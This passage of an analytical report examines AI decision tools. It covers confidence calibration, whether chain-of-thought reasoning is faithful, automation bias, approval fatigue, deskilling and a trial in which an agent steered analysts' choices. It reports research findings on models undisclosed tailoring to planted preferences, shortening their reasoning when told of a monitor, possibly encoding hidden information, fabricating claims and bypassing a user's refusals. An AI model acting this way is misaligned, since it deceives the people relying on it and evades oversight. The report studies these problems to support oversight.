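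On short questions, the better models' accuracy comes close to their stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions on topics such as mental arithmetic, moving objects and the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly recent model. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.053. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found the same on logical proofs. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had a calibration error of 0.27, while Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 0.13 and an accuracy of only 41%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had errors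 of 0.12.

Sánchez's financial questions are closer to office work, and there two leading models behaved very differently. These are the answers to which each gave a confidence of 90% or more:

| Model | Folder | Answers | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Relevant documents only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Everything | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
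| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Relevant documents only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Everything | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

When given only the relevant documents, Sol reported a confidence above 90% for all 123 of its answers, so the scores could not help to sort them. The strict grader accounts for part of Sol's gap, but it graded both models. Across all six models given the full folder, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence of 80% or more. Under a provisional rescoring that accepted more answers as correct, the share fell to about half of wrong answers.

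Stated confidence therefore has some value, but its value varies with the model and the task. Reliable confidence on trivia questions does not show that a model's confidence will be reliable on contracts. An organisation that wants to use stated confidence has to compare it with the outcomes of its own past decisions, and repeat the comparison when the model changes.

### Why nobody can read the computation

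Unlike the Credit Assistant, a language model has no written rules for an analyst to read. It turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through billions of learned multiplications and additions to produce its answer one word fragment at a time. Engineers who have the model can inspect all these numbers, but none is labelled "late deliveries", and the effect of late deliveries on the recommendation is spread over very many of them.

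*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes earlier work that read models' internal activity during reasoning and found that some models settle on an answer early but keep writing out reasoning. However, detecting that a model has settled on Ardent does not explain why it did.

A model's written reasoning may also show less of the work behind its answer. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models when prevented from writing any reasoning before it answers. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take a person. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a version without written reasoning, but the finding still matters to customers because a model that can reach an answer without writing anything down depends less on the steps it does write.

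### Whether the written reasons drove the answer

Most current models write out a "chain of thought" before answering, and many tools also show the user some explanation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which the chain of thought can mislead. The model may settle on an answer as soon as it has processed the prompt and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or it may encode information in its choice of words that a human reader cannot detect.

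Each problem needs its own test. Researchers check for after-the-fact justification by planting a hint and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it. They change or delete some of the written steps to see whether the answer depends on them. They check for hidden information by paraphrasing the reasoning and seeing whether accuracy drops.

Most of the evidence on whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful comes from experiments with planted hints. A researcher asks the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches its answer to B, the hint made the difference, and a faithful account of its reasoning should include the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, the first such experiments found that hints systematically influenced models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025 Anthropic ran the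 test on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that for some types of hint, the reasoning disclosed the influence as little as 25% of the time. However, *Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, at least for hints about the user's opinion.

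In these tests the hint was in the user's message, but in a decision tool it is more likely to come from a retrieved document, such as an old email in which the head of purchasing calls Ardent "our most trusted partner". Gema and colleagues compared these two routes by putting identical text indicating a preference either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. An AI judge read the reasoning to see whether it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this less often when the preference came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. The reasoning was also less transparent about a preference that the model had to infer from raw emails than about one stated in a summary.

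Their most useful figure is the share of all answers that follow the preference silently, which is

silent share = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions it in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without mentioning it in the reasoning. In the experiment, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came through a tool. The absolute levels depend somewhat on which AI model is the judge, but a second judge reproduced the main findings.

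Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer, but this did not reliably help. The difference in openness between preferences in the user's message and those that came through a tool narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became *less* open about preferences in the user's message. A second AI model that read the transcripts for signs of tailoring did only moderately well, scoring 0.71–0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer did not clearly improve its score when the preference had come through a tool.

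Reasoning can also depart from a document that the model was told to follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified three models' reasoning in such cases. For a Claude Sonnet model, 65% of the reasoning contained arguments that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. GPT-4o's main failure was to discuss the document's structure but depart from its content without disclosing this. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81%. Claude's behaviour may be welcome when the source really is misinformation, but a manager who asked for a customer's complaint to be summarised, and sees only the summary, would want to know that the model had corrected the customer.

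The evidence on the newest models is mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that Astra has much more control over what it writes there. In one test, Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately when told about a monitor. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Davies and Bearman add that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. Anthropic's own audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models. Mayne and colleagues, cited by Davies and Bearman, tested 18 leading models and argue that a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour.

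OpenAI's tests were designed to catch a misbehaving model, but there is little reason to expect sabotage from a purchasing tool. The tests with planted preferences are a better guide to ordinary advice. They suggest that a written explanation is some evidence of what influenced a recommendation, but it can't be relied on to mention every influence.

### What the deployer cannot see

A company that buys a tool usually knows even less than these researchers. It may not see the vendor's prompt, which can rule out a supplier as firmly as the certificate rule ruled out Esk. It may see only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none. Providers may withhold the raw text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Even specialists can lack access to a model's reasoning. When Apollo Research tested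 Astra for OpenAI, it had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison because it couldn't see the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

The model's design is also secret. Press reports suggested that Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In the study of invented web addresses, OpenAI's deep research agent may have done better because it cites only pages it has visited, but the researchers could not check this from outside. This matters to a buyer choosing between two such products, because one that can cite only visited pages should keep its advantage on new questions.

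Models also change under the same name. OpenAI warns in its system card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A bank that tested a tool on 500 old loan files in March may therefore be using a different model in June, and the prompt may have changed too. Some models have a date in their technical name, which helps customers keep using the version they tested, but a customer that buys a finished product may not have that choice. The bank can still rerun the 500 files every month to detect changes, although the results would not show what had changed.

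Published test results only partly help a customer check a model's reasons. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each report some, but their tests measure different things, so a customer cannot compare the results.

### Reasons that can be checked

All this is less damaging if the reasons can stand on their own. Whether Ardent's seals cost €82,000 has nothing to do with how the model came to choose Ardent, and the buyer can check the figure by multiplying two numbers. Compare two sentences that a tool might produce:

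- "Ardent offers strong value and has proved a dependable partner."
- "Ardent delivered late on four of twelve occasions last year, according to the goods-received log, entries 14, 31, 52 and 77."

The first reason could appear in a recommendation for almost any supplier. The second refers to a record, so the buyer can check whether the entries are in the log. It also gives her a specific claim to dispute.

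Sánchez calls a reason of this kind a receipt and distinguishes it from a citation. A citation is a pointer that the model supplies, and it may lead to a real document that does not support the sentence. A receipt ties one statement to a particular place in a file, where someone else can confirm that the statement follows. The reader must be able to open that file, so a reference to a vendor's private database is not a receipt, however precise it looks.

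Each statement needs its own receipt, because the same output can contain both sound and unsound statements. While Sánchez was preparing the paper with help from Fable 5, the model produced accurate tables of results and, in the same tone, three unsupported claims about the study, including that it contained no test of long chains of look-ups. Sánchez noticed because he had designed the study. After he checked the files, the model replied that the tables were real and that it had fabricated the claims. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it does show how checking a few numbers and finding them correct can create unwarranted trust in the surrounding explanation.

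If a second company's model checks the first model's recommendation, it may fail on the same cases. In Sánchez's test, the six models tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.43 with the original grader and 0.21 after the provisional rescoring, where zero would mean no tendency to fail together. A second model therefore probably catches some errors, but fewer than it would if its mistakes were independent.

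Checking a recommendation's sources and arithmetic also does not reveal what it omits. The buyer could trace every sentence of the recommendation for Ardent to a real document, redo the arithmetic, find no mistakes and still not learn that Birch was cheaper. To find that out, she would need to know which documents the tool had not read, and then read some of them herself.

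## Automation bias and the loss of attention and skill

The buyer could have found the cheaper seals by opening Birch's contract and reading the appendix. But she had other orders to place, and the recommendation for Ardent looked complete. Research on automation bias suggests that many people in her position would have approved it.

### Why people follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (José Daniel Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, puts the limit of working memory at about four items. A buyer comparing five suppliers on price, delivery record, certificate and contract terms has twenty items to consider. A tool that recommends one supplier spares her this effort, but she has to do most of the comparison herself if she wants to check the recommendation.

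Checking also takes effort. Okumura cites research in which people were especially likely to skip independent verification when they were under mental load. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they already have.

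Some tasks are easier to check than others. A radiologist can check a spot marked by the software just by looking at it. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, and Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that this is why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. Purchasing involves both easy and hard checks. Checking the total for 20,000 seals at €4.10 each takes seconds, but finding out whether another supplier is cheaper means redoing most of the work, so the tool saves no time.

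Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on human oversight, that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A buyer who starts from Ardent will probably ask whether anything is wrong with Ardent, a narrower question than which of five suppliers is best.

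Language models add another reason, because they write well about everything. A colleague who knows less about rubber than about steel usually sounds less sure about rubber, but a model discusses both in the same voice. Okumura points out that this leaves users who can't check the subject with little basis for judging its answers. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

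Part of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled for some as coming from an AI and for others as coming from a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. A tool still makes the problem bigger because it comments on every order, while a colleague comments on only a few a month.

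### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Organisations often measure trust in a tool with a survey, or by counting how often staff accept its recommendations. Neither measure shows whether staff accept the right ones. To find out, organisations have to measure the over-reliance rate (the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept) separately from the under-reliance rate (the share of right recommendations that they reject).

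Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and three buyers review all of them:

| Buyer | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| Carla | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 | 100% | 25% |

All three accept 80% of the advice. Anna catches every error. Ben might as well reject one recommendation in five at random. Carla catches no errors and throws away a quarter of the good advice. In general,

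acceptance rate = p × (1 − U) + (1 − p) × O

where p is the share of recommendations that are right, U is the under-reliance rate and O is the over-reliance rate. Many combinations of U and O give the same acceptance rate, so a manager who sees only that rate cannot tell Anna from Carla. Both rates also require a known right answer, which many management choices don't have.

Even the over-reliance rate can exaggerate a tool's influence, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses, but the doctor saw them in only some. When the assistant was wrong,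 the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. Attributing every accepted error to the tool would therefore overstate its effect, since seeing the suggestion accounted for at most 17 percentage points of the 55.8%. Even that difference could be chance (P = 0.09), and the research team included staff of the company that makes the assistant.

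Comparing each person's answers with and without the tool also gets around the problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did this for 736 answers by physicians. Physicians took the model's advice 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong alone, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right alone and the model was wrong. The same group therefore rejected over a third of the advice that would have corrected them and gave up over a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted.

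Physicians took correct advice 34% of the time when it came without a supporting citation and 77% of the time when it had one. But when the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answer 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one. Both changes would look like progress on a survey of trust. The analysis sorted the model's answers by whether they had a citation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the question. Still, the gap is very large and suggests that many readers treat a citation as a reason to believe a statement without opening the source.

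### Tests with planted errors

Researchers measure over-reliance directly by planting errors in the advice. The most relevant trial for generative models is Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference works. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

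Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

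Only half the cases contained errors, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, scores on the flawed cases must have been about 28 points lower. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who did was therefore probably larger.

The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the 20 hours of training helped, only that they did not solve the problem. On the three cases where the other group saw flawed answers, the control group saw ChatGPT's unaltered ones. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore come from good advice helping the control group, rather than from errors misleading the other group. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

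In the best-known earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, presented as coming from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

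| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 54.5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. A radiologist who gave a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion must have rejected that suggestion. The over-reliance figures are upper limits, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose a different wrong rating. Experience made little difference to under-reliance, but it lowered the upper limit on over-reliance by about 26 points. Still, the very experienced group rated fewer than half of the images with wrong suggestions correctly.

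Every image came with a suggestion, so the study does not show how well the radiologists would have done on the same 12 images without one. The suggestions were also just ratings, without the explanation a language model would add. A fluent argument for the wrong rating could reasonably be expected to cause more errors, but Dratsch and colleagues did not test this.

People do not seem to notice when automation bias affects them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a support tool made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident with the tool, though the difference just missed statistical significance, and their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy. A reviewer who checks the tool's output only when she feels unsure may therefore fail to check cases where it is wrong.

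An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is one of the few direct measurements of errors of omission. The buyer faced the same risk with Dunmore, the supplier that the tool never mentioned.

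### Evidence of weaker influence

In ordinary work the effect can be hard to find. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, a chatbot interviewed two-thirds of the patients and wrote a report on each with likely diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. When patients had used the chatbot alone, their consultations were 28.7% shorter than those of patients who had not used it.

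If the specialists had copied the chatbot, their notes on its patients should have differed from their notes on the others. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment that the specialists recorded. They call these results "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the model's content.

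That conclusion is too strong, because the trial planted no errors and so measured neither reliance rate. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in about two-thirds of the cases compared, and in most of the rest the specialist had recorded no diagnosis. When advice mostly matches what the doctor would have written anyway, the notes look the same whether or not the doctor followed it, and a few copied mistakes among hundreds of patients would not change the average. The trial does show that reading a model's report before every appointment did not noticeably change how these doctors practised, which is some reassurance after the results with planted errors.

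Many experts also reject good advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate, and that highly trained experts did so most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's ten suggestions. The less experienced physicians improved significantly and the specialists did not. When the list lacked the right disease, performance often failed to improve or got worse. As the 736 answers showed, a group of experts can have high rates of under-reliance and over-reliance at once, so distrust of algorithms does not rule out automation bias.

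### How far the medical results carry over

All these experiments used medical staff. A written case with a confirmed diagnosis suits an experiment because everyone agrees on the right answer, which is rarely true of business decisions. The closest business example comes from recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied Jobindex, where recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and can also look at candidates proposed by a recommender system. They decide for each job whether to consult the system, often based on the industry and how hard the job seems to fill. The study concerns gender bias and gives no reliance rates, but it shows why workplace usage figures are hard to interpret, since the jobs for which recruiters consult the system differ from the rest.

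Applying the medical figures to buyers, lenders or officials is therefore an extrapolation. Limited attention and anchoring are not specific to doctors, but the size of the effect could differ in either direction. A loan officer may know her customers better than a physician knows a written case, which should make wrong advice easier to spot. She may also have less specialised training than the radiologists, and inexperienced radiologists did worst.

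### Vigilance when errors are rare

The tools in these experiments also failed more often than most organisations would accept in daily work. In the mammography study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, half of the cases contained a planted error. Frequent errors give people a chance to become suspicious, so over-reliance may be worse with a more accurate tool. On the other hand, a wrong answer in an experiment hurts nobody, so participants may take less care than they would with a patient or their employer's money.

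*Black Box Warning* cites a figure from real practice that is lower than the experimental ones. It comes from a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary drugs. The study is only loosely comparable with the mammography study because the task was different and the software was not generative.

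It is hard to keep checking a good tool because each error takes more checking to find. Suppose a buyer reviews ten recommendations a day and a full check takes 20 minutes. If the tool is wrong one time in five, she spends an hour and forty minutes checking for every error the tool makes. If it is wrong one time in fifty, she spends nearly 17 hours, ten times as long, and encounters an error about once a week.

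The checks may still be worth it, since the mistake over Ardent cost the company about €12,000, far more than 17 hours of a buyer's pay. But the buyer notices every day how much time the checks take, while the company may never learn that it overpaid for seals.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when a system asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. It resembles the alert fatigue of doctors who click past drug warnings. In both cases people choose the click that lets them get on with their work, but clicking past a warning usually means rejecting the tool's advice, while approving a request means accepting it.

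The clearest evidence comes from software development, where AI agents request approval before running commands or changing files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a request to run a short command that starts a script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. An "Approve" button beside a supplier's name has the same weakness if the order's terms are on another screen.

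Reports like these come from people with complaints, so they don't show how often approval fails. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote standing rules stating which actions an agent had to ask about. In that group, the agent took 148 actions that went beyond its task. Participants had personally approved 133 of them, so there was a human in the loop in about nine in ten of these failures. This proportion is not an over-reliance rate, because it leaves out the requests participants refused.

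The same experiment suggests that the number of requests is not the only reason people approve too much. Participants with standing rules saw fewer requests about such actions than the comparison groups did, yet approved a larger share of them. Writing a rule may have already made them feel protected, or they may have asked to be consulted mostly about actions they were inclined to allow.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. Approving everything is not irrational if refusing has so little effect.

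Experience may change how people supervise agents rather than simply wearing them down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, two companies that sell agents, both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A developer who lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". That can work for code, which is often easy to restore, but it works less well for cancelling a credit card or signing an order, where the harm may be done by the time anyone interrupts.

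### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, leaving the operator least prepared to step in when intervention is most needed. The easy cases used to keep the operator in practice, but once the machine handles those, the operator is left with the rare failures, which are harder and come without warning.

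In decision support, the skill at risk is the reviewer's ability to recognise bad advice. A buyer who has compared hundreds of quotes by hand knows to look for discounts in the appendices, but one who joined after the tool arrived may never learn this. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about people who are still learning a task. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between parts of the brain. This is weak evidence of skill loss, because people can be expected to work less hard while a tool is helping them, and it does not show that they write worse afterwards.

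The strongest evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the software. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

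The study did not assign doctors to use the software or go without it, so something else may have changed over those six months. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes that it did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find, and that the patients before and after differed. However, one difference makes the result more convincing, because the later group had more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, and this should have raised the rate. The result is less alarming because the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), although these growths are too rare for a study of this size to show much about them.

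Doctors also disagree about what the drop means. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter in the journal that published the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, a failure of judgement in the moment, from "skill reallocation". In skill reallocation, people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other tasks. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this to the use of calculators, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that if doctors do get worse at working without the software, trials that use those doctors as the comparison group will make the software look better than it is.

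A larger follow-up found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Unlike the Polish study, this one measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

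| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with the software, and neither group did significantly worse after its removal than at the start. Of the six experienced doctors, three did better after the removal and three did worse.

Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone. That would be reassuring for the doctors but less so for an organisation that plans to keep its tool, since its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones. The Norwegian evidence is also limited, because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in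 the last phase, and doctors change over several years for reasons unrelated to software. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it enough to lose anything.

Neither study involved a language model, and spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from reading a contract. How much losing a skill matters also depends on whether anyone still needs it. By 1971 a formula had replaced the middle manager's skill at restocking standard parts, and few companies would want that skill back. But the buyer still needs to be able to compare quotes as long as she has to answer for the choice of supplier, because comparing them herself is how she would learn what the tool tends to miss.

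## How the tool shapes a decision before anyone approves it

The reliance rates don't help when a decision has several defensible answers. Suppose the buyer has now read everything and narrowed the choice to Birch, at €78,000, and Calder, at €86,000. Calder has never been late. Birch has just changed its haulier, so its past record is a poor guide. A late delivery costs about €2,000, so Calder is worth the extra money only if Birch would be late more than four times a year. Nobody knows whether it will be, so two sensible buyers could disagree, and an auditor would find no error whichever supplier the tool recommends.

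The tool can still determine which supplier the buyer chooses. If its search returns last year's overtime reports, lateness will look like the main issue, and if it returns a price history, the saving will. Birch comes first if the tool sorts suppliers by price, and Calder comes first if it sorts them by punctuality. If the order form arrives already filled in for Birch, the buyer needs one click to accept it and several minutes to replace it. A buyer looking at a ranked list of single suppliers may also never think of splitting the order, which could be a good option. The company could buy 16,000 seals from Birch, which still earns the discount, and 4,000 from Calder. That would cost €79,600, only €1,600 more than using Birch alone, and Calder would already be delivering if Birch ran late.

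The World Economic Forum article on AI in business describes the same pattern in hiring and lending, where a recruiter works from a shortlist and a credit officer from a risk score. If 200 people apply for a job and the tool shows the recruiter ten, she has a real choice among the ten, but the tool has already excluded the other 190.

### An agent with a randomly assigned preference

One way to measure this kind of influence is to change what the tool favours and see whether people's choices change with it. Anthropic published a trial of this design, *Who's Aligned to Whom*, in October 2026. For the trial, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 analysts who practise causal inference, the use of data to work out whether one thing caused another.

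The analysts advised an invented farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and then recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4% to justify the service. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. Each faced five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

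| Decision | Option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to average the results | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

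The choice of how to average results can reverse a recommendation, even when each calculation is correct. If one large farm produces 90% of the crop and gains 2% from the service, while nine small farms produce the other 10% and gain 6% each, counting every farm equally gives an average gain of (2 + 9 × 6) / 10 = 5.6%, well above the board's threshold. Weighting the farms by production gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4%, which is below it.

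A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

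On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. This overstates the influence, because an analyst who ignored the agent would still agree with a coin flip half the time. The researchers' main measure avoids the problem by comparing how often analysts chose an option, A, when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative, B:

effect = P(A when the agent favours A) − P(A when the agent favours B) ≈ 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72

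So in roughly 72% of the decisions, the coin flip determined the outcome. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice either way. (This assumes that nobody picked an option just to contradict the agent.)

Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other side, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. According to IT之家, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. The trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed moderate differences between groups.

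### The final recommendation

The agent's preference had a weaker direct effect on the fifth decision, whether to extend the service or end it. It shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The researchers also tested whether the agent led analysts to make recommendations that contradicted their own estimates, such as extending a service that had missed the board's threshold. That effect was 23 percentage points and also not significant (p = 0.11).

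The agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the four earlier choices. The estimate depended on those choices, and once the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, they had less left to argue about. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the preferences assigned to the agent on the four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is consistent with the farm calculations, in which an analyst who has accepted a weighting may have little left to decide.

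A manager who reviews only the final recommendation would therefore miss how the tool shaped it. Turner makes a similar point about data analysis in general, where the code and calculations can all be correct while the conclusion rests on choices the analyst barely considered.

### What the analysts remembered

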